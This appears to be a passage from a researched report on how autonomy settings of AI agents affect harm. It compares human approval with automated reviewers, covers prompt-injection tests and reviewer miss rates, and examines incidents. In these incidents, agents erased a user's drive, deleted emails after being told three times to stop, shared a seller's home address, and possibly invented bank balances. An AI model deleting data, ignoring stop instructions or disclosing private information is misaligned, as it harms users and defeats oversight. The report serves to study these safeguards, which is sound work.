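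Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in their sessions, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline fits what Anderson, Vance and their colleagues found about habituation, but tiredness or a wish to finish could also cause it. Anthropic also doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, for example because people who approve without reading get through more prompts.

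Even early in a session, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so habituation during the session explains only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have already had the habit of approving prompts, and others may have read the command without recognising the danger. Shorter sessions or fewer prompts alone would still have left testers far short of the reviewer's result.

### Would people do better on their own projects?

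Anthropic published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, so it stood to benefit if the testers did poorly. It also chose the commands, or had them chosen, and built the reviewer it compared with the human testers. If the same idea of what counts as dangerous guided both the choice of commands and the reviewer's design, the reviewer had an advantage. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but the context of the experiment matters a great deal.

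The testers worked in a disposable test environment, where a command that wipes a disk is a nuisance rather than the disaster it would be on a programmer's own laptop, and some may have approved such a command for that reason. They were in much the same position as the participants who clicked past a bank's SSL warning because they felt safe in the laboratory. The testers also lacked the knowledge that people have of their own work. A programmer may know that one folder holds the only copy of a client's data, and notice at once when it appears in a command.

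The browser studies give a very rough idea of how much this could matter. In the two laboratory studies of Firefox's redesigned warning, 20% to 45% of participants heeded it on a bank's website. Akhawe and Felt found that people in the field heeded 67% of warnings, which is 1.5 to 3.4 times the laboratory rates. If the same multiples applied to Anthropic's testers, people working on their own projects would block 20% to 46% of dangerous commands. There is no strong reason to expect the multiples to carry over, and the wording of the Firefox warning changed slightly between the studies. But people would have to block about 6.5 times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the reviewer, and nothing in the browser evidence suggests an improvement that large.

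The range of 20% to 46% includes the 39% at which asking first became the best default in the example with 100 users. The share of commands blocked isn't the same as the share of harm prevented, since people may be better at noticing the worst commands. The example also compared prompts with an agent that had no reviewer, which is much easier to improve on than an agent with one.

Other features of the experiment probably helped the testers. They knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. In real use, a harmful action often looks like a sensible next step. In one example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" in a code project, and it also tried to delete branches on the shared server. A busy programmer could easily approve that. Such cases are also harder for the reviewer, which missed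 17% of a small set of real ones in an earlier test.

Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands each side blocked in this experiment, but not how many harmless ones. This omission matters because a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100% and been useless. An earlier version blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions in a test on Anthropic employees' own work, so excessive blocking is unlikely to explain the result, but the two figures come from different tests at different times.

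The 13.6% is also an average over people who each saw a single dangerous command, so it doesn't distinguish those who check everything from those who happened to be paying attention at that moment. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully reviews each action, handing the job to the reviewer is "arguably a regression". But people may not know whether they are that careful, especially after dozens of prompts in an afternoon.

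The experiment compared a person who sees every prompt with a reviewer that works alone. Many products combine the two and ask the user only about suspicious actions. If users answered these prompts as the testers answered the planted ones, they would approve 800 of the 937 commands that the reviewer had rightly stopped. They might well do better, because the prompts would be rarer and could include the reviewer's reason for concern, as a browser's malware warning does. Because there would be a specific reason to stop, the designer could also make "Deny" the prominent button without giving bad advice most of the time.

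## How do users change their settings after setup?

Within a few months, users often change the setting they accepted on the first day. Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, whose users have largely moved towards fewer approval prompts. Some turn approvals off for whole sessions, while others save allow rules one prompt at a time. Some users of Google's Antigravity have installed software that clicks the approval button for them.

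### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked before most actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

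Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation suits Anthropic, which benefits when customers let its agent run for longer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* was more sceptical about the same figures and stressed that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

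The figures may also overstate how much individual people change. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing than most from the start to let an agent run.

### Are experienced users monitoring or just less careful?

A user who approves each action can object by refusing a prompt. Under auto-approval there are no prompts, so the user has to interrupt the agent to object. Some of the rise in interruptions may therefore replace refusals, and the total number of objections could have risen or fallen.

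Suppose each turn contains four prompts and users refuse 3% of them, the rate Anthropic reported in August. About 11% of manually approved turns would then include a refusal (1 − 0.97⁴). Moving another 20% of sessions to auto-approval would remove refusals from about 2% of all turns, which is less than the four-point rise in interruptions. At the 7% refusal rate Anthropic reported in March, the same move would remove refusals from about 5% of all turns, slightly more than the rise in interruptions.

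People's reasons for interrupting Claude show that they were following its work, but not that they would have noticed a dangerous command. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, also found that users were closely involved. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who kept a stable goal and meticulously corrected the agent's output. This type was the most common even in "vibe coding" sessions, where people leave the coding to the agent. But users who correct the code carefully can still ignore the commands that produced it.

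For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 40.2% said they let them run with little monitoring. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and others may have been reluctant to admit it. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests.

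Some of this relaxation may be reasonable. In the same survey, 31.8% said they step back after an agent has performed reliably several times, and 70.1% said they pay closer attention when work is important or risky. But time pressure can override that judgment. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver something, described testing the agent's work and shipping it without reading any of it. Experience doesn't always make users less cautious, though. Another interviewee had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

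The best evidence that people become less vigilant comes from GitHub, where reviewers decide whether to accept the code changes (pull requests) that agents submit. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest.

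The proposed changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation fits the data better than well-founded trust alone. But reviewers have less to say about good code, so better agents could also have produced more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the code's quality over time.

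To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to record what people catch as well as how often they step in. The table shows what each explanation predicts will happen as users gain experience.

| Measure | If users have moved to monitoring | If users have become less vigilant |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and interruptions combined, for the same people | Stay fairly steady on similar work | Fall |
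| Which actions users interrupt | Mostly risky ones | Mostly slow or annoying ones |
| When users interrupt | Before the damage, or while they can still undo it | Often afterwards |
| Planted errors in auto-approved sessions | Users catch about as many as before | Users catch fewer |

The last measure is the most informative, because a better agent gives people fewer reasons to object and so lowers the first measure even if they remain alert. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) shows how such a test could work. It traced how people checked an agent's output in 71 attempts at tasks with silent defects, which a routine check wouldn't necessarily reveal. In 23 of them, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own solution. People did better in a second round, apparently because they targeted their checks better, not because they checked more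 often. A rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% is therefore weak evidence of how well users supervise.

### How "don't ask again" becomes a standing permission

Users can also loosen an agent's limits one command at a time, without ever opening the settings. Suppose the traveller asks Claude Code to organise a folder of tickets, and Claude asks to run a script with the command `python tidy.py`. According to Anthropic, a saved approval works as follows:

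1. The prompt offers "Yes", "No" and often "Yes, and don't ask again for", followed by a pattern. For the command `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the pattern is `npm test *`. The asterisk stands for any text.
2. If the user picks that option, Claude Code saves the pattern as an allow rule, normally in a settings file at the top of the project.
3. In later sessions anywhere in the project, Claude Code compares each proposed command with the saved rules. It checks rules that forbid a command first, then rules that require a prompt, then allow rules.
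4. If an allow rule is the first to match, the command runs without a prompt. This continues until the user removes the rule, either in the `/permissions` menu or by editing the file.

The rule `npm test *` is fairly narrow, but `python *` covers every Python script, including those Claude hasn't written yet. A traveller who meant to allow one tidying script would also allow scripts that delete files, upload them or start other programs. Forbidding `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't prevent a script from deleting them, because Claude Code matches the command's text and not its effect.

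Anthropic now says that a prompt offers to save a rule only when it can show everything the rule would allow. In January, the security company UpGuard (2026) reported that Claude could propose rules allowing Python to run any script. Some users also write such rules themselves, and Anthropic says many set them up for convenience.

If a shell command combines several others, a single click can save up to five rules, and these remain in effect after the session ends. But permission to edit files lasts only for the session. A user who is used to file permissions expiring could easily assume that shell permissions do too.

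Some research prototypes learn from a user's approvals. Michael and Roesner found two that update their rules from decisions made while the agent runs, and users cannot prevent or reverse these updates. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect only fatigue or a deadline.

### What the settings files show

By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python and Node, which it considers essentially the same in practice as allowing any command.

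The paper doesn't say whether those two figures are percentages of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. If they refer to all users, about 97% of the people with rules had given the agent almost unlimited freedom. If they refer only to people with rules, 48% of them had done so, which is about 24% of all active users.

UpGuard's data seems to fit the lower estimate better. It examined 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public projects on GitHub. About 14.5% allowed any Python command, 14.4% any Node command and 2.6% direct access to a shell. Less than a third of the files contained any of these rules, even if none contained more than one. The share of developers with at least one such rule may be higher, because UpGuard counted files and a developer can have several. The files also date from January or earlier, and developers who publish them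 may not be typical.

Few of these developers had set firm limits. UpGuard found that 22.2% of the files let Claude delete files with `rm` without asking, while only 1.1% contained a rule forbidding any action. UpGuard sells security services, so it has an interest in alarming findings, but these are simple counts.

Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines people who had turned off almost every check with people who had saved one rule for running tests, so it is a poor measure of risk. More worryingly, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Bypass mode can be sensible in a disposable sandbox with nothing valuable inside, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those sessions ran in one.

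Anthropic uses these figures, along with the experiment with paid testers, to argue for auto mode. They do show that many users avoided prompts, although some probably did so after considering the risk.

Auto mode suspends the broadest rules but doesn't delete them, so they can also take effect again later. If a user returns to Manual mode to supervise a delicate job, an old rule that allows Python lets scripts run without a check by either the user or the automated reviewer.

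### Extensions that click "accept"

Some Antigravity users installed third-party extensions that accept the agent's requests automatically, to get rid of prompts. One user counted at least 19 such extensions and listed download numbers for 18 of them, which total about 1.04 million. YoloMode had the most downloads, with 288,144, followed by Antigravity Auto Accept with 266,412, Antigravity Auto Run Pro with 192,055 and Antigravity Auto-Accept with 154,821.

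The million downloads may overstate how many people rejected Google's safeguards, because one person can download several extensions, and some of the 18 have other functions, such as tracking usage limits. More importantly, many of these users had already chosen Antigravity's own "Always Proceed" setting for terminal commands, but a bug made the agent keep asking, and the extensions gave them the automatic approval they had already selected.

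The downloads are still good evidence that many people want to work without prompts. But an extension that presses "accept" on every prompt approves destructive commands along with routine ones. The user also has to trust the extension's developer. If Google later added a prompt for a new danger, the extension might accept that too.

### More exposure at the same setting

A user who never changes a setting can still take on more risk by using the agent more. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. If the work is similar, someone who goes from five hours a week to 20 gives the agent roughly four times as many chances to make a mistake.

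Agents can also do more between checks. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the typical Claude Code turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic doubts that better models alone caused it and suggests that heavy users also came to trust Claude with more ambitious work. The longest turns have shortened somewhat since mid-January.

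A more capable model can do more under the same permission. Under an old rule that allows Python, a weak model might write a script that renames files, while a stronger one might reorganise the whole archive. Better models may make fewer mistakes, so exposure won't necessarily rise. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Anthropic doesn't report how much harm the remaining failures caused.

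New connections increase exposure more predictably. An agent that can read from and write to three accounts could copy something from one account into another by six routes. With six accounts, there are thirty. Zetik's *Meta's Muse Draws Privacy Criticism After 900,000 Downloads in 1 Week* (2026), a summary of reporting by WIRED, says that Muse repeatedly pushed users to connect email, bank accounts and documents during testing. A user who refuses at setup may therefore face the same request many more times, and agreeing once is enough to make the connection.

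Vendors can also change what a setting permits, as Anthropic did when it let Claude open email attachments. Or they can move users to a new default, as happened with Claude Code in August. Either change can alter users' exposure to risk without their deciding anything.

### What about people who aren't developers?

Nearly all these figures describe software developers, and there seems to be no comparable public data on how people change the settings of Muse, Instinct or ChatGPT's connected apps over several months. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people without professional software backgrounds chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set before supervising a simulated day of agent actions. That suggests they started cautiously, but one simulated day can't show whether they would still want to be asked after three months of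 prompts.

Users who aren't developers might loosen their settings more slowly than developers do. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare code before releasing it. It expects the move away from approving each action to be slower, or to take a different form, where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. A user can't test an email to a landlord, for example, and interrupting the agent after it has sent the email won't undo it.

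Consumer agents often begin with access that many developers refuse to grant. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58.9% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, which a personal agent like Muse or Instinct needs for much of its work. If users stop checking the agent's actions, as Claude Code's users seem to, it will already have access to their correspondence.

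## How does an autonomy setting change the chance of harm?

Exposure, the harm a user can expect from an agent, depends on the autonomy setting and on several other things. A simple formula separates them:

expected harm = *N* × *d* × *m* × *s*

*N* is the number of actions the agent attempts in a given period, and *d* is the share of them that are dangerous. *m* is the share of dangerous actions that nobody catches in time, and *s* is the average severity of the harm they cause.

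The autonomy setting mainly changes *m*, because it determines whether a user, an automated reviewer or nobody checks each action. It also affects *N*, since an agent that doesn't wait for approval gets more done. It may affect *d* too. For example, Claude Code's auto mode encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, so Claude may act on more misunderstandings.

Connected accounts and sandboxing mostly change *d* and *s*. A read-only mailbox connection makes attempts to delete email harmless, and a sandbox does the same for files outside it. A backup makes some mistakes much less severe, though it doesn't prevent any. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Veronica Rivera, a security and privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, who compares using an agent to giving someone a to-do list and a set of keys. In Rivera's view, the risk "depends on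 which keys you hand over".

### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts 25,000 actions a year and one in 2,000 is dangerous, which makes 12.5 dangerous actions.

The first number is realistic for a regular user of a coding agent. It comes to about 100 actions per working day, or about 24 an hour for someone who uses Claude Code for 20 hours a week, which Anthropic reports as the average. The one in 2,000 figure is purely an assumption.

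The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

| Who checks each action | Dangerous actions missed | Dangerous actions that get through in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (bypass mode) | 100% | 12.5 |
| The user | 86.4% | 10.8 |
| An automated reviewer | 11.0% | 1.4 |
| The reviewer and the user | 10.4% | 1.3 |

At these rates, manual approval prevents fewer than two of the 12.5 dangerous actions. Having the user approve actions as well as the reviewer prevents 0.07 more a year than the reviewer alone, or one every 14 years. The user would have to answer nearly 25,000 prompts a year, which would take about 35 hours at five seconds each.

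The reviewer misses 116 dangerous commands for every 910 that the testers miss. A user who switched from manual approval to the reviewer could therefore let the agent act about 7.8 times as often, or 196,000 times a year, before total harm returned to its previous level. The agent would probably act more often after the switch. If the number of actions rose by 25%, as code changes did among Anthropic's business customers, the reviewer would let through 1.7 dangerous actions instead of 1.4.

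The assumed base rate doesn't affect the 7.8. If only one action in 20,000 were dangerous, every number in the last column would be a tenth as large. The catch rates matter much more. The browser studies suggested, very roughly, that people working on their own projects might block up to 46% of dangerous commands, and Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of a small set of real cases of overreach. With those figures, the agent could act only 3.2 times as often, instead of 7.8. A user who reliably caught more than 89% of dangerous commands would do better than the reviewer did in the experiment.

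The comparison also assumes that the actions each side misses are equally severe on average. If people tend to notice the worst actions and miss the minor ones, manual approval prevents more harm than the table implies.

An agent's access can matter more than its autonomy setting. Suppose a sandbox makes 80% of the dangerous actions harmless (another invented figure). Bypass mode would then allow 2.5 harmful actions a year, compared with 10.8 under manual approval without a sandbox. Using both the sandbox and the reviewer would reduce the number of harmful actions to about 0.3 a year.

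### The same model under two settings

An agent may also do harm because someone has tricked it with instructions hidden in something it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test how often such attacks succeed under different autonomy settings. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and every attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

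The setting made a large difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automated review, so the reviewer prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The setting could make little difference for Claude models, because an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded in bypass mode. In auto mode, none of the 720 attempts on each of three Claude models succeeded. In the formula, the choice of model changed *d* by more than the reviewer changed *m*.

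The attacks were new to every model in the test, although their designers had optimised them against an older Claude model. Trajectory Labs didn't test the protections built into either company's browser extension, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The test also had no manual approval condition, so it can't show whether users would have stopped the attacks.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the Claude Code reviewer with synthetic attacks on coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of the attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were deliberately more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

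### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for differences in real use by examining Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible damage to a whole company.

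Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested. The difference is in the same direction as in the tester experiment, but the ratio of manual to auto is 2.6 instead of 7.8.

Three features of the comparison make it hard to interpret.

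The percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of all sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven auto sessions, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Auto sessions could be flagged more often if, for instance, the systems were more likely to flag a session in which the reviewer had blocked an action. Many flagged auto sessions would then contain no harm. If the systems flagged manual sessions more often, auto mode's real advantage would be larger than it looks.

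Auto mode was still optional, so the users who chose it may have been doing different work from those who didn't. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally would have stayed in manual mode for work in which a mistake could reach severity 7.

A model assigns the grades, and Anthropic gives no figures on how well they match human judgment. The second scale is especially hard to apply to manual sessions. A programmer may never have asked for a database change but may have read the prompt and knowingly approved the change. It isn't clear how the model would grade that.

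Anthropic counted harm per session, which may bias the comparison against auto mode. Auto mode is meant to let Claude work for longer, so each auto session may have contained more actions that could go wrong.

The comparison shows that serious harm occurred in the flagged sessions even with manual approval. It is much weaker evidence that switching a particular user to auto mode would more than halve that user's risk.

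### How many actions are irreversible?

The severity of harm depends partly on whether someone can undo the action. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used Claude to make this estimate from a random sample of 998,481 calls by business customers' agents.

If the same share applied to the agent in the worked example, 200 of its 25,000 actions each year would be irreversible. Most would be actions the user wanted, such as sending emails and paying for bookings. A setting that required approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt the user about four times a week, compared with about 480 times if every action needed approval. This assumes the software can identify which actions are irreversible, and the setting would still allow reversible actions that do harm before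 anyone notices.

The estimate probably doesn't fit a personal agent. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, and programmers can often restore an earlier version of their code. An agent that writes to landlords and buys plane tickets will do irreversible things more often. Anthropic also examined each call in isolation, so it couldn't tell whether a series of harmless-looking steps had an irreversible result. Some calls may have come from tests rather than real use.

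### The drive that Antigravity erased

The next three cases help show which term in the formula a different setting would have changed. They became public because users posted about them, so they aren't evidence of how often such failures happen.

In late November 2025, Google's Antigravity deleted everything on a user's D: drive while trying to clear a project's cache of temporary files. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* gives the command as `rmdir /s /q d:\`. On Windows, `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it and `/q` skips the usual confirmation. The command targeted the whole drive instead of the cache folder.

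The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies the user only as Tassos M, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, and reports that the deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin. Recovery software failed to restore most of the lost media files. Google said it was investigating the report.

According to PiunikaWeb (2025), Tassos had been using Turbo mode, in which Antigravity runs terminal commands without asking. When other users called this risky, he replied that if such a mistake was possible at all, "the only option should be OFF". One commenter, cited in an article in the AI Incident Database, couldn't reproduce the deletion outside Turbo mode.

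A permission prompt would have given Tassos a chance to refuse. The command is short, and a careful programmer might have noticed the missing folder name. But Tassos is a designer, and people expect an agent to run a deletion command when it clears a cache. If he had approved it as readily as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, the prompt probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion. An automated reviewer might have blocked the command, because erasing a drive goes far beyond clearing a cache.

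A sandbox limited to the project folder would have been the surest protection. The agent could still have destroyed the project, but not the rest of the drive, whatever Tassos approved. He had backed up most of his work on another drive, which made the harm much less severe.

*CRITICAL BUG*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes a similar loss of a whole C: drive in July 2026. This single report is unconfirmed, but it suggests that the problem may have continued after Antigravity's first release.

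### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's emails after she had told it to wait. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue attributed this to compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that her instruction was lost in the process.

Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop. It kept running commands, including one with a comment about a "nuclear option" of trashing every email from before 15 February that wasn't on its list to keep.

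Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that, as another precaution, she had already removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, though she may have missed something. Fortune (2026) reports that she called the episode a "rookie mistake". Her explanation that compaction was the cause is plausible, but CoClaw points out that the public evidence doesn't independently confirm it or establish exactly how she had set up the agent.

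Permission prompts would have been more likely to prevent harm in Yue's case than in Tassos's. Yue expected no deletions, so any request to delete email would have surprised her, and her messages show that she quickly recognised the problem. She would still have had to read each request, because the agent mixed harmless searches with the deletions.

Like the agent, an automated reviewer wouldn't have known about Yue's instruction if it had read only the shortened conversation. It could still have objected to the number of emails involved.

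Yue wanted only suggestions, so read-only access would have been enough for her, and it would have blocked every deletion. Even with write access, a stop button that worked from her phone could have limited the damage by reducing *N*, because unlike her messages, it wouldn't have depended on how the model responded.

### Matt Robb's address

In September 2026, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's AI agent Muse answer enquiries about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. He entered his address as the pickup location. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, says Muse offered him "Allow One Time" or "Allow Always". Robb chose "Allow Always", thinking Muse would still ask before accepting an offer.

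Muse agreed on a low price with a buyer and sent him Robb's address. The buyer came with his wife and daughter, and when he wrote that he had arrived, Muse replied "yep I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there and didn't know about the sale. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 pm, left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating, according to *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026). Muse told Robb about it late that night.

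David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, initially responded that Meta had consistently found in similar cases that Muse was following direct instructions and had asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, noted that neither this statement nor Robb's screenshots settled whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

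Meta then reviewed the case. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Singleton concluded there was "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said Meta had told him that his standing permission covered a reply template containing his address, and that it planned to make the prompt clearer.

Muse's explanation to Robb, which was less favourable to Meta, was that it had wrongly treated his separate approvals of the pickup address and the automatic replies as permission to share the address with buyers. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and Muse may have produced an apology that fitted Robb's complaint. But under either explanation, Robb had approved sending replies without realising what they could contain.

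"Allow One Time" would probably have prevented the visit, because Robb would have had to approve a message containing his address. But he would presumably also have had to approve every answer to "Is this still available?", which was the work he wanted to avoid. He would have been better served by a permission to answer questions about the keyboard but not to agree on prices or share the address. The two options he described didn't include the narrow permissions that Meta had outlined to Axios at Muse's launch.

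A more accurate reviewer might not have helped, because Meta's conclusion suggests that its controls treated the replies as already authorised. If a system treats a harmful action as authorised, *m* for that kind of action is close to 1, no matter how well the reviewer detects unauthorised actions.

Robb later told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test whether it had stopped. He said it gave the address to five people. As in Yue's case, an instruction in the conversation didn't reliably restrict what the agent did. Withdrawing the standing permission or Muse's access to the address would have been safer.

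### When there is nothing to approve

Some harm occurs without any action that the user could have refused. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (November 2026) described internal posts by Meta employees who used Muse. Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she said she had never given Muse access to other apps. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to access push notifications on Android phones. Encryption protects a message on its way to the phone, but the notification can include the message's text, which any app with access to notifications can read.

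Muse could apparently read notifications without asking. If so, a stricter approval setting would not have helped, and she would have had to find the notification permission and turn it off. This default increased what Muse could access, even for people who might have been very cautious about what they let it do.

Another employee was chatting with Muse about fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never connected a bank account or discussed banking with Muse, and feared that the balances belonged to someone else. *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta called the mishaps isolated incidents. The posts don't establish where the balances came from, and Muse could have made them up, as it did with some information about purchases. If the balances were real, Muse disclosed them to a stranger, and it could have done so even if their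 owner had required approval for every action.

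## Who answers for the risk once the user has accepted it?

When Muse sent Matt Robb's address to a buyer, Meta found no breach of its privacy controls, apparently because Robb had given the agent a standing permission. That finding addresses only whether the software stayed within the permission. Who should bear the consequences depends on the kind of harm and the country as well as on what the user clicked.

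### What the terms say

Providers' terms tend to put the risk on the user. In late 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms made users responsible for "all Actions", including what Claude did on their devices or through connected services. OpenAI's 2025 terms for users outside Europe capped its liability to a user at the greater of $100 or what that user had paid in the previous 12 months. OpenClaw's MIT licence, a standard open-source licence, provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability for any damage.

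OpenAI's liability cap would come to $240 for a traveller who pays $20 a month. That might cover a cheap flight to Lisbon, but not the loss of a client's tax records. Few users will know about the cap, because people rarely read licence agreements.

In the UK, an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer, even one who clicked "I agree". The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law there, published a statement on 24 November 2026, the day Meta's Muse launched there. According to the CMA (2026), an agent's terms must match how the company markets it, and they "should not contain surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies". Meta changed Muse's terms to make them fairer after several weeks of talks with the regulator, but the CMA doesn't say which ones.

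### When a click counts as consent

Data protection law has stricter requirements for consent by a click than contract law does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it, consent to the use of personal data must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give.

Suppose the traveller agrees to let a company use their email to book a trip. That doesn't cover training a model on the same messages, because consent has to be specific. It also has to be informed, so the traveller must know who will use the data and why. Silence doesn't count, because unambiguous consent takes a clear action. If the traveller connected the mailbox with one tap, the company shouldn't make them search through four menus to disconnect it. Withdrawing consent affects only later use and doesn't make earlier use unlawful.

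The EU Court of Justice applied these rules to a default in its 2019 *Planet49* ruling. Planet49 ran an online lottery in Germany, and its entry form included an already ticked box that allowed advertising cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't valid consent, because the person may never have noticed it. Pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't count as agreeing to the cookies either.

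An agent's provider therefore can't treat a default setting the user hasn't changed as consent, or hide consent to one thing inside a "Continue" button for another. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* objects to OpenAI leaving "Improve the model for everyone" on by default for ordinary users of its agent, and argues that training on people's data should be opt-in for everybody.

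But consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A company may also use data that it needs to carry out its contract with the user, or that serves its legitimate interests, unless the person's interests outweigh them. If the company can rely on one of those grounds, the standard for valid consent doesn't apply. A user who sees a switch already on can't tell from the screen which ground the company is relying on.

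The rules are stricter for sensitive data such as health records, where companies often rely on explicit consent. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warned in a January 2026 report that explicit consent may be hard to obtain for agents, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy's summary, *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. An agent with an open-ended goal can unexpectedly come across sensitive data or infer it. For example, the traveller who says "clear my inbox" may have forgotten that it contains test results from a clinic in March.

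The law firm Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) explains that the rules on automated decisions apply when an agent's actions significantly affect someone. Users must then know that automated decisions are taking place, the company may need consent, and there must be safeguards, including human intervention.

### Deleted files and wrong purchases

Valid consent to data use doesn't determine who bears the loss when an agent deletes a folder or books the wrong week. A user could validly consent to an agent reading every file on a drive, and the agent could still erase the drive.

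Product liability may help when files are deleted. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets courts treat software, including AI systems, as a product. A maker can then be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless, and it can't exclude this liability in its terms. The liability extends to destroyed or corrupted data, provided the owner didn't use the data for work. The directive is due to cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

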